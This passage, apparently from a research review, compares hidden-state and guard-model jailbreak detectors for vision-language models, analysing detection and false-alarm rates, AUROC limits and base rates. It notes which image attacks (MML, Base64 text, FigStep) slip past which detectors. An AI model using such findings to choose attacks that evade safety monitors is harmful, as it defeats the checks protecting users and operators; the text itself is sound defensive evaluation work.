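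Catching every FigStep attack doesn't show that a text-trained detector transfers to image attacks either. FigStep sends nearly the same typed instruction with every picture, so a detector that reads only the text tends to flag all the attacks or none. A perplexity filter, which flags text to which the small language model GPT-2 assigns low probability, received the same text and caught none of the attacks.

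The data used for fitting probably explain some of the false alarms. Azov and colleagues fitted both detectors on SALLIE's validation set, where 14,042 of the 14,292 harmless text prompts are exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The set contains no text prompt injections, which PIShield was designed to detect. PIShield may have learned to flag anything that doesn't look like an exam question, in which case these results would be weak evidence of how well it works with its designers' own training data.

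F1 hides much of this. EEG-Defender's F1 on image inputs was 0.81, which sounds respectable, but flagging every input would have given 0.74.

### A text classifier that reads image inputs

Zou and colleagues ran a more relevant test, applying a linear classifier fitted on text to inputs with images. Used as a detector, it would have caught around 30% of the harmful inputs, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

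We can't tell from these two numbers why the classifier failed. Suppose harmless text scores 1 on average, harmful text scores 5, and the threshold is 3. If adding a picture lowers every score by 3, harmless inputs score −2 on average and harmful ones score 2. The classifier then misses the typical attack, even though attacks still score well above harmless inputs. Resetting the threshold with some harmless pictures would fix this. If adding a picture instead mixed up the order of the scores, no threshold would help. An AUROC would distinguish the two cases, but Zou and colleagues report only accuracies.

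A classifier trained on inputs with pictures did only slightly better in the same study, with an accuracy of about 65%. Zheng and colleagues later reached about 95% on LLaVA with attacks from the same benchmark, using classifiers on attention heads. The harmless inputs were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but 65% is probably well below what a classifier trained on pictures can achieve. This makes it less likely that the pictures hid the harm from all linear classifiers, and training on text may lower accuracy more than Zou and colleagues' comparison suggests.

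Zou and colleagues also don't give separate detection rates for images of text and for generated scenes, and they used no adversarial images.

When Azov and colleagues plotted SALLIE's hidden states in two dimensions, text and image inputs occupied different regions in all three models. This is another reason to expect text-trained detectors to struggle with images, since the images would lie away from all of the detector's examples. The plot can't show how much accuracy a detector would lose, because attacks and harmless inputs could still differ in the same direction in both regions. Rerunning the test without images in SALLIE's stored examples would measure the loss, but the paper doesn't include this experiment.

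### GradSafe adapted on text chats

GradSafe, a detector designed for text models, provides some evidence on adversarial images, although it uses gradients rather than hidden states. A version called GradSafe-Adapt also learns from labelled examples. Liang and colleagues adapted GradSafe-Adapt on ToxicChat, a set of text conversations between real users and an AI system, then tested it on image attacks, with SEED-Bench questions as the harmless inputs.

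The table compares AUROCs before and after adaptation:

| Attack | Qwen2.5-VL, before | Qwen2.5-VL, after | CogVLM, before | CogVLM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MML | 0.995 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| JOOD | 0.915 | 0.357 | 0.452 | 0.544 |
| HADES | 0.903 | 0.950 | 0.542 | 0.984 |
| VAJM | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.904 | 0.973 |
| UMK | 0.966 | 0.978 | 0.875 | 0.963 |
| Average | 0.953 | 0.854 | 0.755 | 0.892 |

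So text examples can make a detector better at catching image attacks. On CogVLM, they improved detection of HADES from barely better than guessing to very good. But on Qwen2.5-VL, they made detection of JOOD worse than guessing, with a random attack scoring lower than a random harmless question about 64% of the time. Testing only on the adversarial images, VAJM and UMK, would have made adapting on text look safe.

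The good results on VAJM may also be easier to achieve than they look. A VAJM attack uses the image to weaken the model's refusal, but the typed text normally still contains the harmful request, so the detector may succeed by recognising harmful text alone. FigStep would better test whether the detector can find harm in an image, because its typed text shows little sign of harm, but it isn't among these attacks.

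The published table also contains mistakes. The LLaVA results for GradSafe-Adapt match those for the original GradSafe to four decimal places on all five attacks, so they are probably a copy and can't count as evidence. For Qwen2.5-VL, the GradSafe-Adapt scores are new, but the row showing Learning to Detect's improvement over them comes from the comparison with the original GradSafe. That row lists a 9% gain on JOOD, but the gain over GradSafe-Adapt's AUROC of 0.357 would be about 180%.

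Liang and colleagues give no false-alarm rates for the adapted version. The unadapted version flagged 64.9% of harmless inputs on LLaVA and 44.7% on Qwen2.5-VL in the mixed text and image test from *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection*. Those rates depend on the threshold, but they are a reason not to assume that a high AUROC on SEED-Bench means few false alarms on other datasets.

None of these studies trains a hidden-state classifier on text alone and then reports its detection and false-alarm rates separately for typographic and adversarial images. A developer would need those results before relying on a text-trained detector.

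### What a classifier learns from text

A text-trained detector can transfer a concept of harm to images only if it has learned one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one behind MMJailBench) argue that probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to hidden states, mostly learn phrasing and suspicious words instead. The experiments in their paper, *False Sense of Security*, use only text prompts, on Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models of various sizes.

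Linear probes trained on last-token states from the last layer were at least 98% accurate when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. Other probes were trained on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful questions from one of two datasets, then tested on prompts from other datasets. They caught 0% to 31% of HarmBench requests and 0.4% to 43% of AdvBench requests. They also flagged 5% to 21% of harmless prompts from Dolly, another instruction dataset.

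Some detection rates are so low that the training data are probably the cause. Alpaca is mostly instructions, while the harmful training prompts were largely questions. A probe could separate the two by classifying questions as harmful and instructions as safe, and it would then miss AdvBench requests, which are also mostly instructions. Learning to Detect had the opposite mismatch, with harmless questions and harmful commands.

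A more careful experiment changes the content of a prompt while keeping its form. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of prompts with harmless ones, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original attacks still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts, depending on the model and datasets. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless prompts to change their phrasing as well. The table shows the percentage flagged before and after, for probes trained with Alpaca:

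| Model | AdvBench, harmless content | AdvBench, also paraphrased | HarmBench, harmless content | HarmBench, also paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6 | 17.3 | 75.5 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 4.0 | 79.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.6 | 0.2 | 63.5 | 0.0 |

This is strong evidence that these probes respond to the phrasing of a request. It doesn't show that they ignore harm completely, since they flagged fewer prompts once the harmful content was gone. A language model also wrote much of Alpaca, so GPT-4o's paraphrases may resemble the harmless training data for reasons unrelated to the original phrasing, which could make the probes less likely to flag them.

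Individual words matter too. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which contain words such as "kill" in harmless questions.

The other argument in *False Sense of Security* is weaker. Classifiers that only count words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%, when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. This shows that a classifier can pass the usual test without understanding the prompts, but a probe with the same accuracy might still use information other than word and phrase counts.

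If text probes do rely on phrasing, they could miss a FigStep picture because it might not produce the pattern they associate with harmful typed requests. They could also flag a picture of a harmless numbered list because the instruction resembles ones they were trained to flag. Neither error has been measured for these probes, and a probe trained on more varied data might behave quite differently.

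### OmniGuard and aligned layers

*OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) is based on the more optimistic idea that a model may represent a sentence and its translation, or a picture and its caption, in much the same way at some layers. A classifier that reads those layers should then depend less on the language or modality of a harmful request.

To find the layers, they compute a score from the cosines between pairs of representations:

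$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \cos(e_i, v_i) - \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \cos(e_i, v_j)$$

For pictures, $e_i$ represents a caption, $v_i$ represents the matching picture, and $N$ is the number of pairs. The first term is the average similarity of matching pairs, and the second is the average similarity of mismatched pairs. If matching pairs average 0.95 at one layer and mismatched pairs average 0.90, the score is only 0.05, because mismatched pairs are almost as similar as matching ones. A layer with averages of 0.80 and 0.50 scores 0.30 and is the better choice.

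On Molmo-7B, a vision-language model, the score peaked at layer 22 of 28. Verma and colleagues measured it on 517 ordinary questions with pictures from MM-Vet2, using captions that Molmo generated. At the chosen layer, OmniGuard averages the states of all tokens and passes the result to a small neural network, which classifies the input as harmful or harmless.

The evidence for transfer between languages is fairly good. Verma and colleagues trained a text version on about half of 73 languages, including artificial ones such as Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters, digits and symbols. Average accuracy was 81.9% on the languages left out of training and 84.9% across all 73.

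OmniGuard's image classifier, however, is trained on inputs with images rather than on text alone. It uses 2,000 harmful inputs from JailBreakV-28K, 1,024 harmful inputs from VLSafe, and the 517 harmless inputs from MM-Vet2. The text, image and audio versions use three different models, each with its own classifier. A high alignment score shows that a picture resembles its caption more than it resembles other captions, but not that the boundary between safe and unsafe text also separates safe and unsafe pictures. Training on the captions and testing on the pictures would check this, but the paper doesn't report that test.

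These are the percentages of image attacks that OmniGuard classified correctly:

| Attack set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FigStep | 100 |
| HADES | 100 |
| SafeBench | 91.6 |
| RTVLM | 89.0 |
| MML, rotated text | 100 |
| MML, mirrored text | 100 |
| MML, replaced words | 99.6 |
| MML, Base64 | 0.4 |

Average accuracy was 95.4% on the six sets that pair an image with a query and 79.8% on the five MML variants. All of these sets contain only attacks, so accuracy equals the detection rate, and a detector that flagged every image would score 100%. Verma and colleagues name no harmless image test set, and the training data already include all of MM-Vet2. False alarms are a particular concern because OmniGuard was trained on almost six harmful inputs for each harmless one, which could easily make it flag harmless inputs too often.

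The perfect result on FigStep isn't evidence of detecting a new attack either, since JailBreakV-28K includes attacks made with FigStep. The Base64 result at least shows that OmniGuard doesn't flag every image. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that OmniGuard may miss harmful inputs that the underlying model doesn't understand. If Molmo can't decode Base64 from an image, it probably can't answer the hidden request, so the miss would do little damage. But the paper doesn't report how often these attacks succeed against Molmo, so this is only a guess.

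Choosing a layer by its alignment score helped on text. In four tests of toxic language, accuracy averaged 73.4% at the chosen layer of Llama 3.3 and 59% to 68% at three other layers. No such comparison exists for images, so it's unclear how much the alignment score contributed to the image results.

### Choosing layers with text

A detector relies much less on text when text is used only to choose its layers, because it can still learn what image attacks look like at those layers. Representational Contrastive Scoring works this way. With layers chosen using paired text prompts from the SGXSTest dataset, it reached AUROCs of up to 0.986 on a mixture of text and images. Hua and colleagues found that noisier, unpaired prompts led to much the same layers, so the choice doesn't seem to depend on carefully matched examples.

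This shows that researchers can use text to find good layers for a test that mixes text and images. But the published results combine the two, so a layer could have an excellent overall score and still be mediocre on images.

SALLIE's settings suggest that the best layers can differ. Azov and colleagues chose ranges separately for text and images, numbering the layers from 0:

| Model | Layers in model | Range for text | Range for images |
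|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 34 | 0–16 | 17–33 |
| Phi-3.5 | 32 | 0–15 | 8–15 |
| SmolVLM2 | 24 | 12–23 | 18–23 |

On Gemma-3, the ranges don't overlap, so a developer who chose layers using text would have used none of those selected for images. On the other two models, the image range lies within the text range, so the text layers might have worked reasonably well.

The contrast on Gemma-3 may be smaller than it looks. The search considered only seven broad ranges of layers, such as the first half or the last quarter of the network, and it chose the number of neighbours and the compression at the same time. For text, SALLIE used 3 neighbours and compressed the states to 64 numbers, while for images it used 11 neighbours and no compression. The late layers may therefore have scored best only in combination with the other settings, perhaps by a small margin. Running the image test on layers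 0 to 16, with only the threshold reset, would show how much the text-based choice of layers hurts detection, but the paper reports no such run.

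## Why reported detection and false-alarm rates disagree

Three other groups have tested HiddenDetect on their own data, which makes it useful for comparing published results. Its AUROC on FigStep attacks is 0.846 in the original paper and 0.577 in a later one. In other tests, its results range from nearly perfect ranking to no attacks caught. Most of this spread comes from differences in the attacks, harmless inputs and thresholds, so the papers mostly don't contradict each other. The two FigStep figures do seem to conflict, and the published details aren't enough to explain why.

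### HiddenDetect in four papers

The table shows one striking result from each paper:

| | Jiang and colleagues | Hua and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | Azov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | LLaVA-1.6-7B | LLaVA-1.6-7B | LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.6-7B |
| Layers read | 16–29 | 16–29 in their main test | 16–29 on LLaVA, 24 on Qwen | not stated |
| Harmless inputs | MM-Vet | about 100 questions from MM-Vet2 | 400 questions from SEED-Bench | 460 from MM-Vet, HallusionBench and LLaVA-Bench |
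| Attack | FigStep | FigStep | MML | FigStep |
| Threshold rule | none needed | none needed | none needed | at most 0.1% false alarms on validation data |
| Result | AUROC 0.846 | AUROC 0.577 | AUROC 0.453 on LLaVA, 0.337 on Qwen | 0 of 200 attacks caught |

Only the first two columns give the same measure for the same attack. MML doesn't appear in the original paper, so HiddenDetect's low AUROCs on it show a new weakness but don't contradict the paper's results. HiddenDetect usually rated MML attacks as safer than ordinary questions, perhaps because a request hidden in a puzzle barely shifts the model's hidden states towards refusal words.

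The poor results on Qwen2.5-VL may also be partly due to the settings. Liang and colleagues read only layer 24 on this model, and only layer 26 on CogVLM. HiddenDetect adds up its layer scores with the trapezoid rule, which gives zero for a single layer, so they must have computed the score in some other way. Hua and colleagues read layers 22 to 26 on the same Qwen model.

### Two results for FigStep

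Chance is unlikely to explain the 0.27 gap between 0.846 and 0.577. Hua and colleagues had only about 100 harmless questions, but even with as few as 30 attacks, the sampling error of their AUROC would be about 0.06 by a standard approximation.

They also got a lower figure on MM-SafetyBench, 0.827 instead of 0.997. Since both results fell, the cause is probably something the two tests shared, such as the harmless questions or how the detector was run.

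Liang and colleagues provide a useful check on the harmless questions, because they changed those and kept the model, the attacks and the detector the same. These are HiddenDetect's AUROCs:

| Model | Five attacks, SEED-Bench | Five attacks, MM-Vet2 | MML only, SEED-Bench | MML only, MM-Vet2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.867 | 0.807 | 0.453 | 0.325 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.676 | 0.816 | 0.337 | 0.576 |
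| CogVLM | 0.941 | 0.820 | 0.913 | 0.694 |

On LLaVA, the change lowered the score by at most 0.13 on any attack. MM-Vet and its successor MM-Vet2 are presumably more alike than SEED-Bench and MM-Vet2, so the harmless questions probably explain only part of a gap of 0.27. The same questions can also make detection harder on one model and easier on another. In the table, MM-Vet2 lowered the average on LLaVA and CogVLM but raised it on Qwen, where detection of MML went from worse than guessing to slightly better.

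The choice of layers could explain more of the disagreement. In HiddenDetect's own paper, using other layers lowered its AUROC to 0.502–0.640 on FigStep images and 0.750–0.960 on MM-SafetyBench. Both results from Hua and colleagues lie within those ranges. However, they list layers 16 to 29 for LLaVA in their main test, as in the original paper, and they probably didn't change the range between tests.

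Reported rates may also disagree because researchers format the inputs slightly differently, for example in the system prompt or the typed instruction that accompanies the picture. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found an example while testing guard models, which are separate classifiers that screen requests before the main model answers. In one version of their harmless image test, the request appeared in the typed text as well as in the picture, and a text-only guard blocked 74% of these inputs. When they removed the typed copy, it blocked none. Two tests with the same name can therefore give a detector very different inputs, although formatting may matter less for HiddenDetect because it also processes the picture.

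Running the released HiddenDetect code on both sets of harmless questions, with the same FigStep images and prompt format, would probably show within an afternoon why the reported rates disagree.

### A better score on the harder test

Hua and colleagues also ran HiddenDetect in their main test, which mixes text and images and is meant to be harder. HiddenDetect's AUROC on LLaVA was higher there, at 0.901, than in the easier test, where it was 0.805 for all attacks together.

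The text inputs probably explain this. More than half of the main test is text, all of it from XSTest or from the text version of FigStep that Jiang and colleagues made. HiddenDetect scored 0.868 and 0.976 on those two sets in its own paper, so it could reach a combined score of 0.901 even if it detected image attacks much less well.

The main test is also the best outside evidence on HiddenDetect's false alarms:

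| Model | Detection rate, % | False-alarm rate, % | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 79.9 | 16.8 | 0.901 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.4 | 37.3 | 0.799 |
| InternVL3-8B | 68.7 | 57.1 | 0.759 |

The InternVL3 row needs some caution because its numbers are inconsistent. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs, its detection and false-alarm rates would give an accuracy of 55.8% and an F1 of 0.61, but the paper reports 62.5% and 0.55. Even without that row, the false-alarm rate more than doubles from LLaVA to Qwen, so a rate measured on one model doesn't reliably predict the rate on another.

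### What an AUROC guarantees

A high AUROC can hide a low detection rate, and it is possible to work out how low. Let $A$ be the AUROC, $a$ the false-alarm rate that an operator is willing to accept, and $d$ the detection rate at that point. AUROC equals the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 1. For false-alarm rates below $a$, detection can't be higher than $d$, and above $a$ it can't be higher than 1. So

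$$A \le a\,d + (1-a) \quad\Rightarrow\quad d \ge 1 - \frac{1-A}{a}$$

At a false-alarm rate $a$ of 1%, an AUROC of 0.995 guarantees that the detector catches at least half of the attacks, but an AUROC of 0.99 does not guarantee that it catches any. If the operator accepts only 0.1% false alarms, even an AUROC of 0.999 does not guarantee that the detector catches any attacks.

Most detectors do better than this minimum, but by very different amounts. The table compares it with the detection rates that Liang and colleagues measured for HiddenDetect, using SEED-Bench questions as the harmless inputs:

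| Model and attack | AUROC | Guaranteed at 1% false alarms | Measured at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, HADES | 0.998 | 75% | 95% |
| LLaVA, VAJM | 0.993 | 32% | 80% |
| CogVLM, UMK | 0.968 | 0% | 63% |
| LLaVA, JOOD | 0.958 | 0% | 58% |
| LLaVA, UMK | 0.931 | 0% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, HADES | 0.915 | 0% | 21% |
| CogVLM, MML | 0.913 | 0% | 0% |

On LLaVA, HiddenDetect has an AUROC of 0.931 for UMK, which most papers would present as a good result, but at this threshold the detector misses 88% of the attacks. The last two rows have almost the same AUROC, but the detector catches a fifth of the attacks in one row and none in the other.

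A looser threshold helps a lot with UMK. At the threshold Liang and colleagues set on MOAT, HiddenDetect's F1 on VAJM was 0.967. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs, that implies a false-alarm rate of at most 7%. Given this limit, the F1 of 0.673 on UMK implies a detection rate of 51% to 54%, so allowing a few more false alarms would raise detection from 12% to about half. The looser threshold wouldn't help with MML on CogVLM, where F1 was zero because the detector still caught no attacks.

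The same reasoning applies to the 200 FigStep images that HiddenDetect missed in the tests by Azov and colleagues. A detector with an AUROC of 0.846 can miss every attack at false-alarm rates up to 15.4%, and they aimed for 0.1%, so the misses are compatible with the original result. The detector also flagged none of the 460 harmless test images, so the threshold was probably stricter than it had to be to avoid false alarms on them. A lower threshold might have caught some of the attacks, but Azov and colleagues don't report an AUROC that would show how many.

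The paper reporting these results describes HiddenDetect as measuring how far an input lies from harmless reference points. HiddenDetect doesn't work that way, so the paper may have tested the wrong method. But it reports using the public code, and with a separate threshold for text, HiddenDetect caught 83% of jailbreaks from the StrongREJECT dataset while flagging 2% of harmless prompts. The code was therefore probably working, and the description is probably just imprecise. On the other image attacks, HiddenDetect caught 3% of the Astra injections and 11% of those from VPI-Bench.

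### 100,000 requests

Even accurate detection and false-alarm rates can mislead if attacks are rare. In the main test of *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection*, the Mahalanobis version of Representational Contrastive Scoring caught 97.2% of attacks on LLaVA and flagged 15.2% of harmless inputs. About 86% of the alarms in this test are real attacks because it has as many attacks as harmless inputs, and that share would be lower if attacks were rarer.

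Suppose instead that a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. (This share is invented, and the true one varies between products.) The detector catches about 97 of the attacks and flags 15.2% of the other 99,900 requests, which is about 15,200 false alarms. Fewer than one in 150 alarms is an attack. At one minute per alarm, a person would need about 255 hours to check them all.

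The table adds two other cases:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.2% | 15.2% | 97 | 15,185 | 0.6% |
| 97.2%, if it stayed the same | 0.1% | 97 | 100 | 49% |
| 12%, HiddenDetect on UMK | 1% | 12 | 999 | 1.2% |

Nobody has measured the second row, which looks far better. To cut false alarms from 15.2% to 0.1%, the operator has to raise the threshold, and some attacks will then fall below it. The detection rate would have to be measured again at the new threshold. It can't be higher than 97.2%, and it could be zero even with an AUROC of 0.986.

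Hua and colleagues acknowledge that most real requests are harmless, and say they chose a balanced test to get statistically reliable results. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but to predict how a product would behave, a reader has to redo the calculation with a realistic share of attacks.

False alarms matter less if an alarm only triggers a second check, so a detector that raises far too many to refuse requests could still be useful for choosing which ones to check. Azov and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-Mini, asked directly whether an input was an attack, flagged 0.2% of harmless images and missed 33% of FigStep attacks. If it reviewed only the 15,282 flagged requests and its mistakes were independent of the detector's, the two together would catch about 65 attacks with about 30 false alarms. GPT-4.1-Mini alone would catch 67 with 200 false alarms, but it would have to process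 every request. The mistakes are probably not independent, since both could misclassify the same unusual harmless image, so the real result would be somewhat worse.

### When the attacker can choose

Averaging over several attacks also hides large differences between them. At a 1% false-alarm rate on LLaVA, HiddenDetect caught an average of 49% of attacks across the five methods in the SEED-Bench test, but its detection rate ranged from 95% for HADES to zero for MML. An attacker who has tried all five will use MML, which makes the average irrelevant.

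Zhang and colleagues tested guard models on 100 harmful requests, each rewritten in eleven ways, five as encoded text and six as images. They counted a request as broken if any version worked. With the best single guard in place, an attacker could break 66% of the requests on Qwen2.5-VL and 82% on InternVL3-8B. The average success rate of a single attack was only 17% to 20%, about a quarter as high, because different attacks worked on different requests.

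The tested defence has the main model write out what the picture shows and restate any encoded request in plain language, so that the guard can read it. Transcription alone raised the share of image attacks that text-only guards blocked from zero to between 67% and 90%. It also raised false alarms, by an amount that depended heavily on the guard. On Qwen, the share of harmless images blocked rose by 9 percentage points with LlamaGuard-3 and by 69 points with WildGuard.

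No combination of guard, model and defence in the main grid kept the attacker's success at or below 40% while refusing fewer than 70% of harmless requests. The harmless requests come from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of prompts that look dangerous, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. Qwen refused 26% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts even without a guard.

These results are for guards that read text or images, so the counting method applies to hidden-state detectors but the numbers don't. For each harmful request, a researcher could record whether at least one attack both evades the detector and gets a harmful answer. Liang and colleagues built four of their five attacks from the same MM-SafetyBench requests, so most of the data needed already exists.

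### The detectors side by side

The table lists representative results for the main detectors. The results come from different attacks, harmless inputs and thresholds, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Detector | Training or reference data | Part of the activations | Attacks tested | Harmless test inputs | Error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect, LLaVA-1.6 | 20 refusal words and 12 examples | last-token states, layers 16–29, scored against the words | text, FigStep, adversarial images | XSTest, FigStep-style text, VizWiz | 80% caught, 17% false alarms |
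| Learning to Detect, LLaVA-1.6 | 200 plain requests and 320 harmless inputs | unsafe probability at each accurate layer | cross-modal, HADES, adversarial images; the revised paper adds flowcharts | SEED-Bench; MM-Vet2 in the revised paper | at 1% false alarms, 99.9% caught with SEED-Bench and 49% with MM-Vet2 |
| Representational Contrastive Scoring, LLaVA-1.6 | 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs | compressed last-token state, layer 16 | text, FigStep, adversarial images | XSTest, FigStep-style text, VizWiz | 97% caught, 15% false alarms |
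| SALLIE, Phi-3.5, threshold reset | 20,000 attacks and 45,000 harmless inputs | last-token states, several layers | FigStep, injections in images | MM-Vet, HallusionBench, LLaVA-Bench | 98% caught, no false alarms in 460 |
| JailNeurons, LLaVA-1.5 | a few hundred attacks and MM-Vet questions | fewer than 600 entries from seven layers | JailBreakV, FigStep, JAMLLM | MM-Vet, MM-Bench, text, agent tasks | 94% of JAMLLM caught, 0–2% false alarms |
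| Safety heads, LLaVA-1.5 | attacks and matching harmless requests | selected attention heads | MM-SafetyBench, VLGuard, adversarial images | matching harmless requests | 95% accuracy on MM-SafetyBench |
| NEARSIDE, LLaVA | 500 pairs of clean and adversarial images | one direction in the last layer | adversarial images | clean versions of the same inputs | 43–88% caught, 0.4–9% false alarms |
| OmniGuard, Molmo-7B | 3,024 harmful and 517 harmless image inputs | average of all token states, layer 22 | typographic, HADES, MML | none named | 0.4–100% caught, false alarms not reported |

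SALLIE, JailNeurons and Learning to Detect with SEED-Bench have the best figures in the last column, but all three did much worse when tested with other harmless inputs or on another model.

All of these results come from small open-weight models and research datasets. The detectors have also had little testing against attackers who know about them and try to evade them.

Live traffic would give an operator a much better estimate of the false-alarm rate. The operator could run the detector on real requests without blocking any, then have people check a sample of the alarms. This would take some computing time. HiddenDetect took 0.67 seconds per input on LLaVA in the tests by Liang and colleagues, and 0.42 seconds per image input in those by Azov and colleagues, on different hardware. The detection rate is harder to estimate this way, because an attack that the detector misses looks like any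 other request in the logs. In the example with 100,000 requests, the detector misses about three attacks and leaves roughly 85,000 requests unflagged, so a reviewer checking unflagged requests at random would have to read nearly 30,000, on average, to find one missed attack.
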